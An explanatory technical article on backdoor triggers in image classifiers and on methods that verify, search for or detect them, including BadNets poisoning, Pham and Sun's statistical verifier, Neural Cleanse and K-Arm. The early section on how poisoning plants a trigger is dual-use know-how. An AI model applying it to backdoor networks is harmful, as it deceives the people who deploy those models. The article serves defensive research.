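# Searching for backdoor triggers in neural networks that cannot be certified clean

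## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to certify a network clean

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small white square in one corner. The network labels pictures without the square as well as any other network does, but gives nearly every picture with the square the same label, called the target label. Anyone who downloads a trained network, or pays another company to train one, has reason to ask whether it contains a backdoor. A verifier, a program that analyses whole sets of inputs at once, can try to prove that no trigger exists. If the proof fails, an optimiser can search for one.

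### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 rows and 28 columns, so it becomes 784 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each hidden layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces one score for each of the ten digits, and the network chooses the digit with the highest score as the label. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, write the network as a function N from pixel values to scores, and the label of an image I as L(N(I)), where L picks the position of the largest score. Training sets the weights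 and constants, after which N is fixed and anyone who has the network can run it as often as they like.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to plant a backdoor in a neural network without changing its architecture. The attacker trains the network for a customer, who will accept it only if it scores well on images the customer has held back. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, adds a bright pixel or small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gives the copies false labels. The network is then trained on the original images and the altered copies together. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so the pattern distinguishes the copies from the originals, and the network learns to associate it with the false labels. *BadNets* reports that some filters in the first layer of the trained network responded specifically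 to the pattern.

They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Compared with an honestly trained network, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the bright pixel, the network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The customer's held-back images contain no bright pixel in the corner, so checking accuracy on them could not expose the attack. The method also worked on a traffic-sign network, which labelled a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it.

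These attacks on single pairs of digits changed the label of only one digit. Pham and Sun study a broader kind, in which the trigger is meant to work on an image of any digit. Their attacker puts a white 3×3-pixel square on 20% of the training images and gives them all the same target label. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished network instead of poisoning the training data.

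### Stamping and the success rate

Stamping means overwriting. Take an image I and a trigger S of height h and width w, and let (p, q) be the place where the trigger's top left corner goes. The stamped image I_S is then, in every colour channel,

I_S[i, j] = S[i − p, j − q] if p ≤ i < p + h and q ≤ j < q + w,

I_S[i, j] = I[i, j] for all other pixels.

The trigger's pattern and position stay the same for every image. The trigger also has to be small for the question to be interesting, because a good classifier should output "cat" when a picture of a cat covers the entire photograph.

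*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses a more general formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Here Δ is a pattern the same size as the image, and the mask m holds one number per pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image is unchanged. Values in between blend the two, which goes beyond strict stamping.

Triggers rarely work every time, so the definition needs a success rate, which is the share of eligible test images that receive the target label once they carry the trigger. In their experiments, Pham and Sun exclude images that the network already misclassifies without a trigger and images that it already gives the target label. Without the second exclusion, any pattern would count as a perfect trigger for 7 in a network that labels every image "7". Suppose a network labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 950 of those are sevens.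 Then 8,550 images are eligible, and a trigger for 7 must get 6,840 of them labelled "7" to reach a success rate of 0.8.

### How a trigger differs from an adversarial example

Long before they studied backdoors, researchers knew that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The attacker uses the network to compute the change for one particular image. Wang and colleagues point out that this change does not work on other images, whereas a backdoor trigger makes the network assign the target label to arbitrary images. They add that an adversarial attack needs no access to the training, while a backdoor has to be put into the network by someone.

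A discovery from 2016 makes that line harder to hold. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change that fools a network on most images. A universal adversarial perturbation, in their definition, is a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

- its size ‖v‖ is at most a chosen bound ξ;
- for images x drawn at random from the natural ones, the label of x + v differs from the label of x with probability at least 1 − δ.

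"Universal adversarial perturbations" computes, for each of six well-known networks, a single vector that changes the network's labels for most images when added to them. The vector was limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10, on images whose largest pixel value averages about 250. It changed the label on 77.8% to 93.7% of the validation images, depending on the network. None of the six networks had been backdoored.

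A universal perturbation changes every pixel slightly, whereas stamping a trigger replaces a few pixels completely. The perturbation also succeeds if the label changes at all, but a trigger has to produce one particular label. In practice, this second difference is smaller than the definitions suggest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most perturbed images ended up in a handful of "dominant labels", although their algorithm did not target any label.

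### What a certificate would have to prove

Fix a network, a trigger shape, a target label t and a threshold θ, say 0.9. A certificate of absence has to establish the following:

*For every pattern S of that shape, and every position, the share of eligible images I with L(N(I_S)) = t is below θ.*

A network is not clean if some pattern, at some position, reaches the success rate θ. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses a stricter condition and asks whether there exists a patch such that all inputs carrying it receive the target label. This amounts to setting θ to 1, but real attackers can accept a lower success rate. Wurm also fixes the patch's position, lets its pixels take values from a finite list, and describes Pham and Sun's problem as essentially the same.

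The order of "there exists" and "for all" matters because a backdoor requires a single patch that works on every image. If the order were reversed, each image could have its own patch, and the question would be about adversarial examples. Networks fail that test far more easily. Most verification research concerns a still simpler property, local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image changes the label the network assigns it.

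There are too many possible patterns to try them all. A three-by-three square of greyscale pixels with 256 levels each can take 256⁹ forms, about 4.7 × 10²¹, and fits into an MNIST image at 676 positions. A verifier therefore has to rule out whole sets of patterns in one step.

Pham and Sun's tool, which combines such proofs with random sampling of images, returns one of three verdicts. SAFE means it has gathered enough statistical evidence, at error rates the user sets in advance, that no trigger of the given shape reaches a success rate of θ for the given target label. UNSAFE means it has produced a trigger and measured a success rate of at least θ. UNKNOWN means it did neither. Each verdict holds only for the shape, label and threshold tested. A network rated SAFE for three-by-three squares at θ = 0.9 could still have a four-by-four trigger, or a three-by-three one that works 85% of the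 time.

### Why a verifier raises false alarms

Verifiers often return UNKNOWN because of how they handle infinite sets of inputs. Computing exactly which scores a network can produce from such a set usually takes too much computation, so the verifier computes an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce but that may contain others. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest values for each number in the network.

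A network with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU to [0, 1], so the negated second term lies in [−1, 0], and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1]. Each step is correct, but the method does not track that both terms come from the same x, so it allows for the case where one is 1 and the other is 0. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives the general rule that subtracting an interval from itself yields [low − high, high − low], although the right answer is [0, 0].

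Now suppose that the target label wins only when this output exceeds 0.5. It never does, but the interval [−1, 1] includes values above 0.5, so the verifier cannot rule out an attack that is impossible. An interval of [−1, 0.4] would still be far too wide, but it would prove that no attack exists, because the true outputs cannot lie outside the interval. Albarghouthi (2021) works through nearly the same example, with x and −x, in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* and concludes that these methods can prove that a property holds, but when they fail, the property may or may not hold.

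Better approximations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Zonotopes, which Albarghouthi covers next, record how each number depends on shared variables, so for x between 0 and 1 the two terms cancel and the answer is exactly 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, however, ReLU bends in the middle of the range. The true difference is still 0, but the zonotope method gives each ReLU its own error term of size 0.25 and treats the two errors as unrelated, so it produces [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic would again give [−1, 1].

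### Finding a trigger and failing to find one

A trigger is easy to check by stamping it on the eligible test images, running the network on each, and counting how many receive the target label. If the share is at least θ, the claim that no such trigger exists is false for that test set, however the pattern was found. The count should include images that weren't used to find the pattern, because a pattern tuned to five images may fail on the next five hundred.

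The verification community already applies this rule in its annual contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the tool reporting the violation must supply a concrete input to prove it. The organisers run that input through the network themselves and ignore the output the tool recorded. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

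Even this check can be inexact, because computers round their arithmetic and an input very close to a decision boundary can get different labels from different software. Since 2026 the contest has had a separate category for counterexamples whose outputs meet the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A tool that finds one keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. Rounding is probably a minor problem for triggers, because a success rate is an average over many images, and a few borderline images matter only if the rate is almost exactly θ.

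A failed search is far less conclusive. The optimiser may have started in the wrong place or stopped too early, and it has tried only a tiny fraction of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ combinations of pattern and position. UNKNOWN means that both the search and the proof failed. The failed proof adds little to the failed search, since the bounds may simply have been too loose for the proof to succeed.

### Two meanings of "clean"

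"Clean" can describe a network's behaviour, meaning that it has no trigger, or its history, meaning that nobody has tampered with it. Definitions of backdoors and triggers differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor by its history, as a hidden pattern "trained into" a network. The glossary entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* from NIST, the US standards agency, also depends on history, because it requires the behaviour to be one that an adversary selected. Two other definitions don't mention an attacker. Pham and Sun count any small image as a trigger if it achieves the required success rate, and Wurm counts any patch that works on all inputs.

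Tampering and working triggers don't always occur together. Poisoning sometimes fails, leaving a network that someone tampered with but that has no working trigger. Pham and Sun also found working triggers in a network they had trained on ordinary data. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, met the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be exploiting a planted backdoor or acting as an adversarial example, because the two behave so similarly. The evaluators tried to separate them by training the test networks to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but the confusion still affected results throughout the programme.

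From here on, a clean network is one trained in the ordinary way on unpoisoned data, even if it turns out to have triggers. A planted trigger is one that someone built in on purpose, and a natural trigger is one that works on a clean network. An UNSAFE verdict can mean either kind, because the tool receives only the network and some test images, with no record of the training. A SAFE verdict doesn't show that the network is clean either, because someone may have poisoned it with a larger square than the one the tool checked for.

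## How a verifier turns to search when its proof fails

A trigger has to work on thousands of images, far more than a verifier can analyze together, so Pham and Sun verify small random samples instead. Their procedure repeatedly draws K images, where K is 5 or 10, and checks whether any trigger of the given shape makes the network assign the target label to all K. A statistical test then uses the results to draw a conclusion about the success rate.

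### One draw of K images

With a three-by-three trigger on MNIST digits, the procedure checks all 676 positions one at a time. At each position, it lets the nine pixels under the trigger take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the other 775 pixels of each image fixed, and computes bounds on the network's ten scores for every image. For each image, it uses these bounds to write a set of inequalities that the nine pixel values must satisfy for the target label to win. The trigger is the same on every image, so all K sets have the same nine unknowns. The procedure combines the sets and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the inequalities or proves that none exist.

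If none exist, no trigger at this position works on all K images. A quick comparison often proves this without the solver. If even one image has a rival label whose lowest possible score is at least as high as the target label's highest possible score, no trigger at this position works on that image, so none works on all K.

If the solver finds values, they may still fail on the real network because the bounds are an over-approximation, so the procedure stamps them on the K images and runs the network. If the network gives all K images the target label, the procedure has found a trigger. Otherwise, the solver's answer was spurious, and an optimiser adjusts the nine pixels to close the gap between the target label's score and the highest score among the other labels. If the optimiser also fails, the position stays undecided and the procedure moves on to the next position, where it may still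 find a trigger.

A draw counts as SAFE only if the procedure has excluded every position. If the procedure finds a trigger that works on all K images, it measures the trigger's success rate on the whole test set. If the rate is at least θ, the run ends with an UNSAFE verdict. Otherwise, the draw counts as failed.

### Bounds that keep track of the trigger

The bounds come from DeepPoly, an over-approximation that describes each neuron by its lowest and highest possible values and by two linear expressions, which bound it from below and above in terms of the neurons in the previous layer. Multiplying by weights and adding constants are linear operations, so DeepPoly represents them exactly. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains that a ReLU whose input never changes sign also causes no loss of precision, because it either always outputs 0 or always outputs its input.

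DeepPoly needs to approximate a ReLU only when its input can be either negative or positive. If such a ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, DeepPoly bounds the output from above by the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the end points of the ReLU's graph over that range, and from below by either 0 or z. To get the tightest bounds, it substitutes these expressions into one another, layer by layer, until only input pixels remain.

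A made-up example shows why the link back to the pixels matters. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel t between 0 and 1, and the network contains a neuron y = ReLU(2t − 1). The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its linear upper bound is y ≤ t. On image A, the target label wins when y is at least 0.4. The real network needs t ≥ 0.7 for that, but the bound requires only t ≥ 0.4. On image B, the target label wins when t is at most 0.3. Each image has some value of t that makes the target label win, so neither is safe alone. But t cannot be both at least 0.4 and at most 0.3, so the solver proves that no single value works on both images. Interval arithmetic would miss this contradiction because it keeps no link between y and t.

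If the target label instead wins on image B for any t up to 0.6, the true requirements, t ≥ 0.7 and t ≤ 0.6, still conflict, but the bounds allow any value from 0.4 to 0.6. The solver might return 0.5, which fails on the real network. The optimiser then finds no trigger, because none exists, and the position stays undecided. If the target label wins on image B for any t up to 0.8, the solver might still return 0.5, but the optimiser can then move the pixel to 0.75 and produce a real trigger.

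### Turning many draws into a verdict

Suppose a trigger with success rate θ exists. It works on all K independently drawn images with probability θ^K, and when it does, the draw cannot be SAFE. The probability of a SAFE draw is therefore at most 1 − θ^K. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is 1 − 0.59049 = 0.40951. If clearly more than 41% of draws are SAFE, the network has no such trigger.

Loose bounds don't spoil this argument, because they can only lower the share of SAFE draws and so make the procedure more cautious.

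Pham and Sun use a sequential probability ratio test to decide when they have seen enough draws. It sets a margin δ on either side of the limit, p₀ = 1 − θ^K + δ and p₁ = 1 − θ^K − δ, and after n draws, z of them SAFE, it computes

R = (p₁/p₀)^z × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − z).

R compares how well p₁ and p₀ fit the results so far. The verifier returns SAFE once R falls to β/(1 − α), and UNKNOWN once R rises to (1 − β)/α. The parameter β is the tolerated chance of a wrong SAFE verdict, which means accepting a high share of SAFE draws when the true share is low, and α is the tolerated chance of rejecting a high share when the true share is high.

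With α = β = δ = 0.01, p₀ is 0.41951 and p₁ is 0.39951. Each SAFE draw multiplies R by about 0.952, and each other draw multiplies it by about 1.034. R starts at 1 and has to fall to 0.0101, which takes 95 draws if all of them are SAFE. Pham and Sun report 95 rounds for target label 0 on a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. Label 2 took 188 rounds, which by the formula means 133 SAFE draws and 55 others.

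The same calculation gives the minimum for the other settings tested. The last column shows the procedure's average time per target label for a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons. The averages include any runs that hit the two-hour limit.

| θ | K | Limit on SAFE draws, 1 − θ^K | Fewest draws for a SAFE verdict | Average time per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.410 | 95 | 32 minutes |
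| 0.9 | 10 | 0.651 | 150 | 47 minutes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.672 | 155 | 56 minutes |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.893 | 206 | 69 minutes |

### Why K can be neither very small nor very large

At K = 1 and θ = 0.9, the limit is only 0.1. The procedure would have to prove that slightly more than a tenth of images resist every possible patch, since a trigger that fails on more than a tenth of images can't reach a success rate of 0.9. Each proof is hard to get because, with one image per draw, the patch can be tailored to that image. The network would have to be robust to adversarial examples, and networks usually aren't. Pham and Sun therefore expect most draws to fail and the run to end in UNKNOWN.

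A larger K makes each draw easier to prove, because one resistant image is enough to exclude a position, but more of the draws have to succeed. At K = 10 and θ = 0.8, more than 89% of draws must be SAFE, so a network will never pass if the bounds are too loose on one draw in five. Each draw also takes longer when the procedure has to examine many images at every position.

The statistical test limits how large K can be. With δ = 0.01 and θ = 0.9, p₀ rises above 1 at K = 44, but a probability cannot exceed 1. With θ = 0.8, this happens at K = 21. Pham and Sun chose K = 5 and K = 10 after preliminary trials and left the best choice of K as an open question.

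### What a SAFE verdict guarantees

The procedure checks every position, but assumes that the trigger sits at the same one in every image. Under this assumption, β caps the chance of a wrong SAFE verdict at about 1%, but the margin δ weakens this cap near the threshold. For K = 5 and θ = 0.9, the cap applies to triggers with a success rate of about 0.903 or more. With a trigger at exactly 0.9, the probability of a SAFE draw can be as high as 0.40951, halfway between p₀ and p₁, where the test is about equally likely to give either verdict. Clearing all ten target labels takes ten runs, which can raise the chance of at least one wrong SAFE verdict to nearly 10%.

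A SAFE verdict does not rule out weaker or larger triggers. For a trigger of unknown shape, Pham and Sun suggest checking a square big enough to cover it. This check can miss a trigger smaller than the square, because the procedure assumes that every pixel in the square is the same on all K images, while the pixels around the trigger differ from image to image. The suggestion does work where the surrounding pixels hardly vary, as in the dark corners of MNIST images.

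Some other attacks need only small changes to the procedure. If the backdoor is meant to affect images of one true label, the verifier can draw only images with that label. A blended trigger mixes its pattern with the image instead of overwriting it, so the stamped pixels differ between images. If the user knows the mixing proportion, the relation between the pattern and the stamped pixels is still linear and fits into the same constraints. The procedure still can't handle triggers that vary freely with the input. Some change the whole image, which makes the bounds very loose, and others, such as simulated reflections, are hard to write as constraints.

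### What the procedure costs

The time for one DeepPoly calculation grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer. The procedure repeats the calculation for at least one image at every position in every SAFE draw. The minimum of 95 draws therefore takes at least 64,220 calculations for one target label, and up to five times as many if all five images need checking.

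Pham and Sun tested a network with five hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, which has about 50,000 weights and constants. On a 16-core machine, this took 5.7 hours per label at θ = 0.9 and K = 5, and every label hit the ten-hour limit at θ = 0.8 and K = 10. On a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, a single draw of 100 images took almost four hours. At that pace, 95 draws would take more than two weeks. They ran the full procedure on only six networks, all small.

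### Handing the question to existing verifiers

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses off-the-shelf verifiers for its proofs and works with one image at a time. Given an image, a position and a label, the verifier either finds trigger pixels that produce the label or proves that there are none. If the verifier finds pixels, VPN tries them on a set of test images and accepts them as a trigger when at most k images fail to get the label. Otherwise it excludes those exact pixel values and calls the verifier again. Once the verifier has ruled out every position and label for k + 1 images, any trigger would fail on more than k images, so VPN declares the network free of poisoning. The reasoning is the same as Pham and Sun's at K = 1, with a count of images in place of a statistical test.

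The weak point is that the search must call the verifier repeatedly. Forbidding one combination at a time makes almost no progress against 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patterns, so the search needs a time limit (1,800 seconds in the MNIST experiments). When time runs out, the published algorithm returns "invalid", as it does when the verifier has proved that no pixels work. A network can therefore pass just because the verifier took too long. Pham and Sun's procedure counts an undecided draw as evidence against a SAFE verdict, so that verdict is far more trustworthy than VPN's "poisoning free".

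VPN is more convincing as a way of finding triggers. Sun and colleagues used 16 images and set k to 15, so the search stopped at the first pixels that worked on any one image. Even so, the triggers it found in two poisoned MNIST networks succeeded 94.7% to 96.7% of the time on the network they came from. They succeeded 39.9% to 81.1% of the time on larger convolutional networks trained on the same poisoned data. On traffic signs, one verifier took 5,108 seconds to find a trigger that worked on just over 30% of images. It worked on 60% of images when tested on another network, which had 494,251 parameters.

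This suggests getting around the size limit by training a small network on the same data, finding a trigger there, and testing it on the large one. If the trigger works on the large network, that proves the large network has a trigger, but a proof that the small network has none doesn't carry over without further assumptions. Someone who has downloaded a finished network also may not have the data needed to train the small one.

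Sun and colleagues also ran VPN on clean networks. It found a trigger for the digit 2 that worked on 57.3% of images in one network and 68.2% in another. These figures include images that already show a 2, so they would be a few points lower under the stricter definition of success rate. The trigger did not transfer to clean convolutional networks, and they suspect that it depends more on the network's structure than on the data.

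### Certifying predictions instead of networks

Randomised smoothing gives a different guarantee. It adds random noise to an input many times, takes a majority vote over the resulting labels, and calculates how much an attacker would have to change the input to overturn the vote. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) extended this to backdoors in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* by counting the training data as part of the input. They made 10,000 noisy copies of the training images and labels, trained a network on each copy, and had the networks vote on a noisy version of each test image. The larger the majority, the more changes an attacker can make anywhere in the training data or test image without changing the prediction.

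The method was tested on telling 1s from 7s, with 100 training images whose pixels had been rounded to black or white. It guaranteed a correct label for 36% of test images when an attacker could change at most two pixels or labels in total. A three-by-three square can exceed that limit, since it can change nine pixels in the test image alone. The guarantee applies to the vote of 10,000 specially trained networks, so it can't certify a single network that somebody else has trained.

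Later work also protects predictions but disagrees about the method. *RAB* (2020) applies smoothing to the trained classifier as well as to its test inputs. *PECAN* (2023) criticises probabilistic certificates as computationally demanding and ineffective in practice, and instead gives a deterministic guarantee using networks trained on separate parts of the data. *Cert-SSB* (2025) argues that deterministic methods scale badly and that smoothing is more practical for large datasets such as ImageNet. The most recent of these, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), combines randomised training and randomised prediction in one certificate, and its experiments still use MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. All these defences have to be in place during training, so they help someone who trains a network on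 data of doubtful origin but not someone who receives the finished network.

### Proofs about one shared change

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents the closest successor to Pham and Sun's joint constraints for finished networks. The method was designed for small changes to every pixel. It also computes linear bounds in terms of one change shared by all images. It then searches for the change that leaves as many images as possible without a guarantee of the right label, using a yes-or-no variable for each image to record whether the bounds still provide that guarantee. This gives a minimum accuracy for the whole batch, so the method doesn't need many draws of images in which one change must cause an error on every image. The number of yes-or-no variables depends on the number of images and labels, not on the size of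 the network.

On one MNIST network, with each pixel allowed to move by 8/255, guaranteed accuracy rose from 40.7% when each image was bounded separately to 52.0% when the same change had to apply to every image. Zeng and colleagues also derive a correction that extends the guarantee from a batch to all images of the same sort. At 90% confidence, it subtracts about 11.5 percentage points for a batch of 100 images and about 3.5 for a batch of 1,000.

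But on Zeng and colleagues' largest MNIST network, the guarantee at 8/255 was zero with either method. Stamped triggers are even harder to rule out, because they can change a pixel by its full range. At that strength, the guarantees looked the same for poisoned and clean networks, and Zeng and colleagues concede that the guarantees are not very useful.

Pham and Sun bound each image separately and combine the images only in the solver. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) computes tighter bounds by considering several images together, and can rule out a shared change even when the proof fails for each image on its own. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) instead trains networks so that their resistance to shared changes is easier to prove.

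Researchers have also tried to avoid enumerating positions. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into blocks and lets the attacker alter at most k of them, each by a limited amount. Modelling the choice of blocks exactly is slow, so the method instead limits the total change summed over all blocks. This allows every attack that the exact version allows, plus some others, and takes less than 3% of the time. On a network trained to resist adversarial examples, it verified 91% of images, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. It verifies each image separately, so a backdoor check would still have to require the same trigger on every image. The check would also have to let the attacker replace pixels completely.

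*CBD* (2023), short for certified backdoor detector, guarantees that it will detect certain attacks, but it cannot certify that a network is clean. It computes a score for the suspect network and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares the score with those of reference networks, to limit how often it flags a clean network. It also derives conditions under which it is certain to flag an attack. Attacks are more likely to meet these conditions if the trigger changes the image only slightly and keeps working when disturbed by noise. A network that *CBD* does not flag may still contain a trigger outside those conditions.

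### How large a network can be

Researchers run verifiers on far larger networks when the question concerns a single image. The largest network in the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That benchmark dates from 2022, so the contest's maximum network size has not grown since then. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions about small changes to a given image. On a new benchmark of deliberately hard questions, the best tool settled 38 of 60.

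Proofs about triggers cover much smaller networks. The contest's largest network is nearly 3,000 times the size of the largest one on which Pham and Sun ran their full procedure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still describes formal verification as unable to scale to large networks with many branches. Faster verifiers alone may not close the gap, because Wurm proved that the exact trigger question belongs to a complexity class that researchers believe is harder than the class for questions about single images.

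## How optimisation finds a trigger

When the solver's answer turns out to be spurious, Pham and Sun's procedure passes the patch to an optimiser. The optimiser needs a loss, a number that measures how far the patch is from working, and it changes the patch to make this number smaller. Pham and Sun compute the loss from two scores on each stamped image: n_s, the score of the target label, and n_o, the highest score of any other label. The loss for one image is

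0 if n_s > n_o, and n_o − n_s + ε otherwise.

The constant ε is tiny, for example 10⁻⁹, and makes a tie count as a failure. The total loss is the sum over all K images, and a total of zero means the patch works on all of them. The network and the images stay fixed, so the patch is the only variable.

### One patch and five images

A made-up linear classifier shows why a single patch can change the label of many images. It has two labels and a patch of four pixels, each between 0 and 1. The target label's lead over its rival is

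g + 0.8p₁ − 0.5p₂ + 0.6p₃ + 0.3p₄,

where p₁ to p₄ are the patch pixels and g is the contribution of the rest of the image. The target label wins when its lead is above zero. The table gives the lead on five images with three different patches.

| Image | Black patch (0, 0, 0, 0) | Grey patch (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Best patch (1, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
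| 3 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Total loss | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The black patch adds nothing, so its column shows g itself. The grey patch adds 0.6 to every lead, which flips only image 2. The best patch is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative. It adds 1.7 and flips images 1, 2 and 4.

An optimiser finds the best patch by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the target label's lead on every image, so the gradients of all the failing images point the same way and add up. In this example, the optimiser starts from the grey patch. At each step it moves each pixel against the gradient by a tenth of the gradient's size, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. It flips image 4 at the first step and image 1 at the second, and reaches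 the best patch at the seventh.

No patch can add more than 1.7, so none works on image 3, which needs more than 2.0, or image 5, which needs more than 3.1. The patch still works on 60% of the images, even though nobody poisoned the classifier.

### What changes in a real network

A ReLU network behaves linearly only while the same neurons stay on. Which neurons are on depends on the whole image, so the weights on the patch pixels differ between images and change as the patch changes. Brightening a pixel may help on one image and hurt on another, and the optimiser follows the sum of these effects. One patch can still work on many images if the effects are mostly in the same direction. Poisoning makes this more likely because the network learns to respond to the same pixels in the same way whatever else the image shows.

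The optimiser can also get stuck. Suppose the patch is a single pixel t, and the target label's lead is 3·ReLU(t − 0.6) − 0.1t − 1. At t = 1 the lead is 0.1, so a white pixel is a working trigger. At t = 0.5 the ReLU outputs zero, and only the term −0.1t changes with the pixel. An optimiser that starts there darkens the pixel until it reaches t = 0, where the lead is −1, and stops. Starting from t = 0.7, it would brighten the pixel and find the trigger. The point t = 0 is a local minimum of the loss, where any small change raises the loss although a large change would reduce it a lot.

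### Searching for the smallest trigger

Pham and Sun's search needs to know the trigger's shape, and it tries the positions one by one. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method on which most later searches build, needs neither. It optimises the pattern Δ and the mask m together, so the search itself settles the trigger's shape and position. For a target label t, it minimises

ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

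over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the target label. It is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. Unlike Pham and Sun's loss, it never quite reaches zero, so images that already receive the target label continue to influence the search.

The second term, |m|, measures the size of the trigger by summing all the mask values. A mask that fully covers a four-by-four square has size 16. The weight λ sets the balance between a small trigger and a reliable one. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images receive the target label.

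Neural Cleanse runs one search per label for the smallest trigger, then checks whether any result is unusually small. If a square of 16 pixels makes the network label everything "4", the smallest trigger for that label has at most 16 pixels. For labels without a planted trigger, the smallest pattern that works should be much larger.

The check uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Suppose the ten searches on a digit network return triggers of sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median size is 71, and the median distance from it is 8. Wang and colleagues multiply this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, which gives 11.9. The smallest trigger is 59 below the median, so its anomaly index is 59/11.9, or about 5. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose trigger is smaller than the median and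 has an index above 2, so it flags this label but not the one with the next smallest trigger, 60, whose index is only 0.9.

This test compares labels with one another, so it assumes that most of them have no planted trigger. It also can't distinguish a planted trigger from one that is small for some other reason. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels and one planted trigger, it flagged the right label and 23 others.

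The recovered trigger often differs from the planted one. On MNIST, the attacker's square had size 16 and the recovered pattern size 12. On one face-recognition network, the sizes were 576 and 171. In two other networks, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the recovered patterns were about 6 and 11 times smaller and appeared in a different part of the image. All the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues explain the differences by saying that the network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the planted trigger, and that the penalty on size removes pixels that aren't needed for the trigger to work.

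### Dividing the time between labels

Running one search per label takes a long time when there are many labels. On the network with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. For larger networks, a full scan could take up to 17 days. The scan takes even longer if the trigger may work only on images of one true label, because it then has to cover every ordered pair of labels. A network with 1,000 labels has 999,000 such pairs.

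Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping every search after a few steps and finishing only the 100 most promising ones, plus a random sample for comparison. This took 1.3 hours and still found the infected label. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that this shortcut is risky. After a short warm-up, the true target label had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the poisoned TrojAI networks they examined. In the others, stopping early could discard the right label before its search had made progress.

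The K-Arm method ranked first or second in the first four rounds of TrojAI, in which teams of researchers submitted programs to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. It treats the choice of label as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a budget between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label, or pair of labels, is an arm. K-Arm first optimises every arm for two rounds. In each round, it looks for a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images. After that, it optimises one arm per round, choosing at random with probability 0.3 and otherwise taking the arm with the highest rating. The rating is the sum of how fast the arm's trigger has been shrinking and a term that grows as the trigger gets smaller.

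Triggers are large at first, so how fast they shrink matters more in the early rounds. A label without a planted trigger may shrink quickly and then stall. Its rating then falls, and K-Arm switches to another label. By the end, the true target label had the smallest trigger in about 90% of the poisoned networks.

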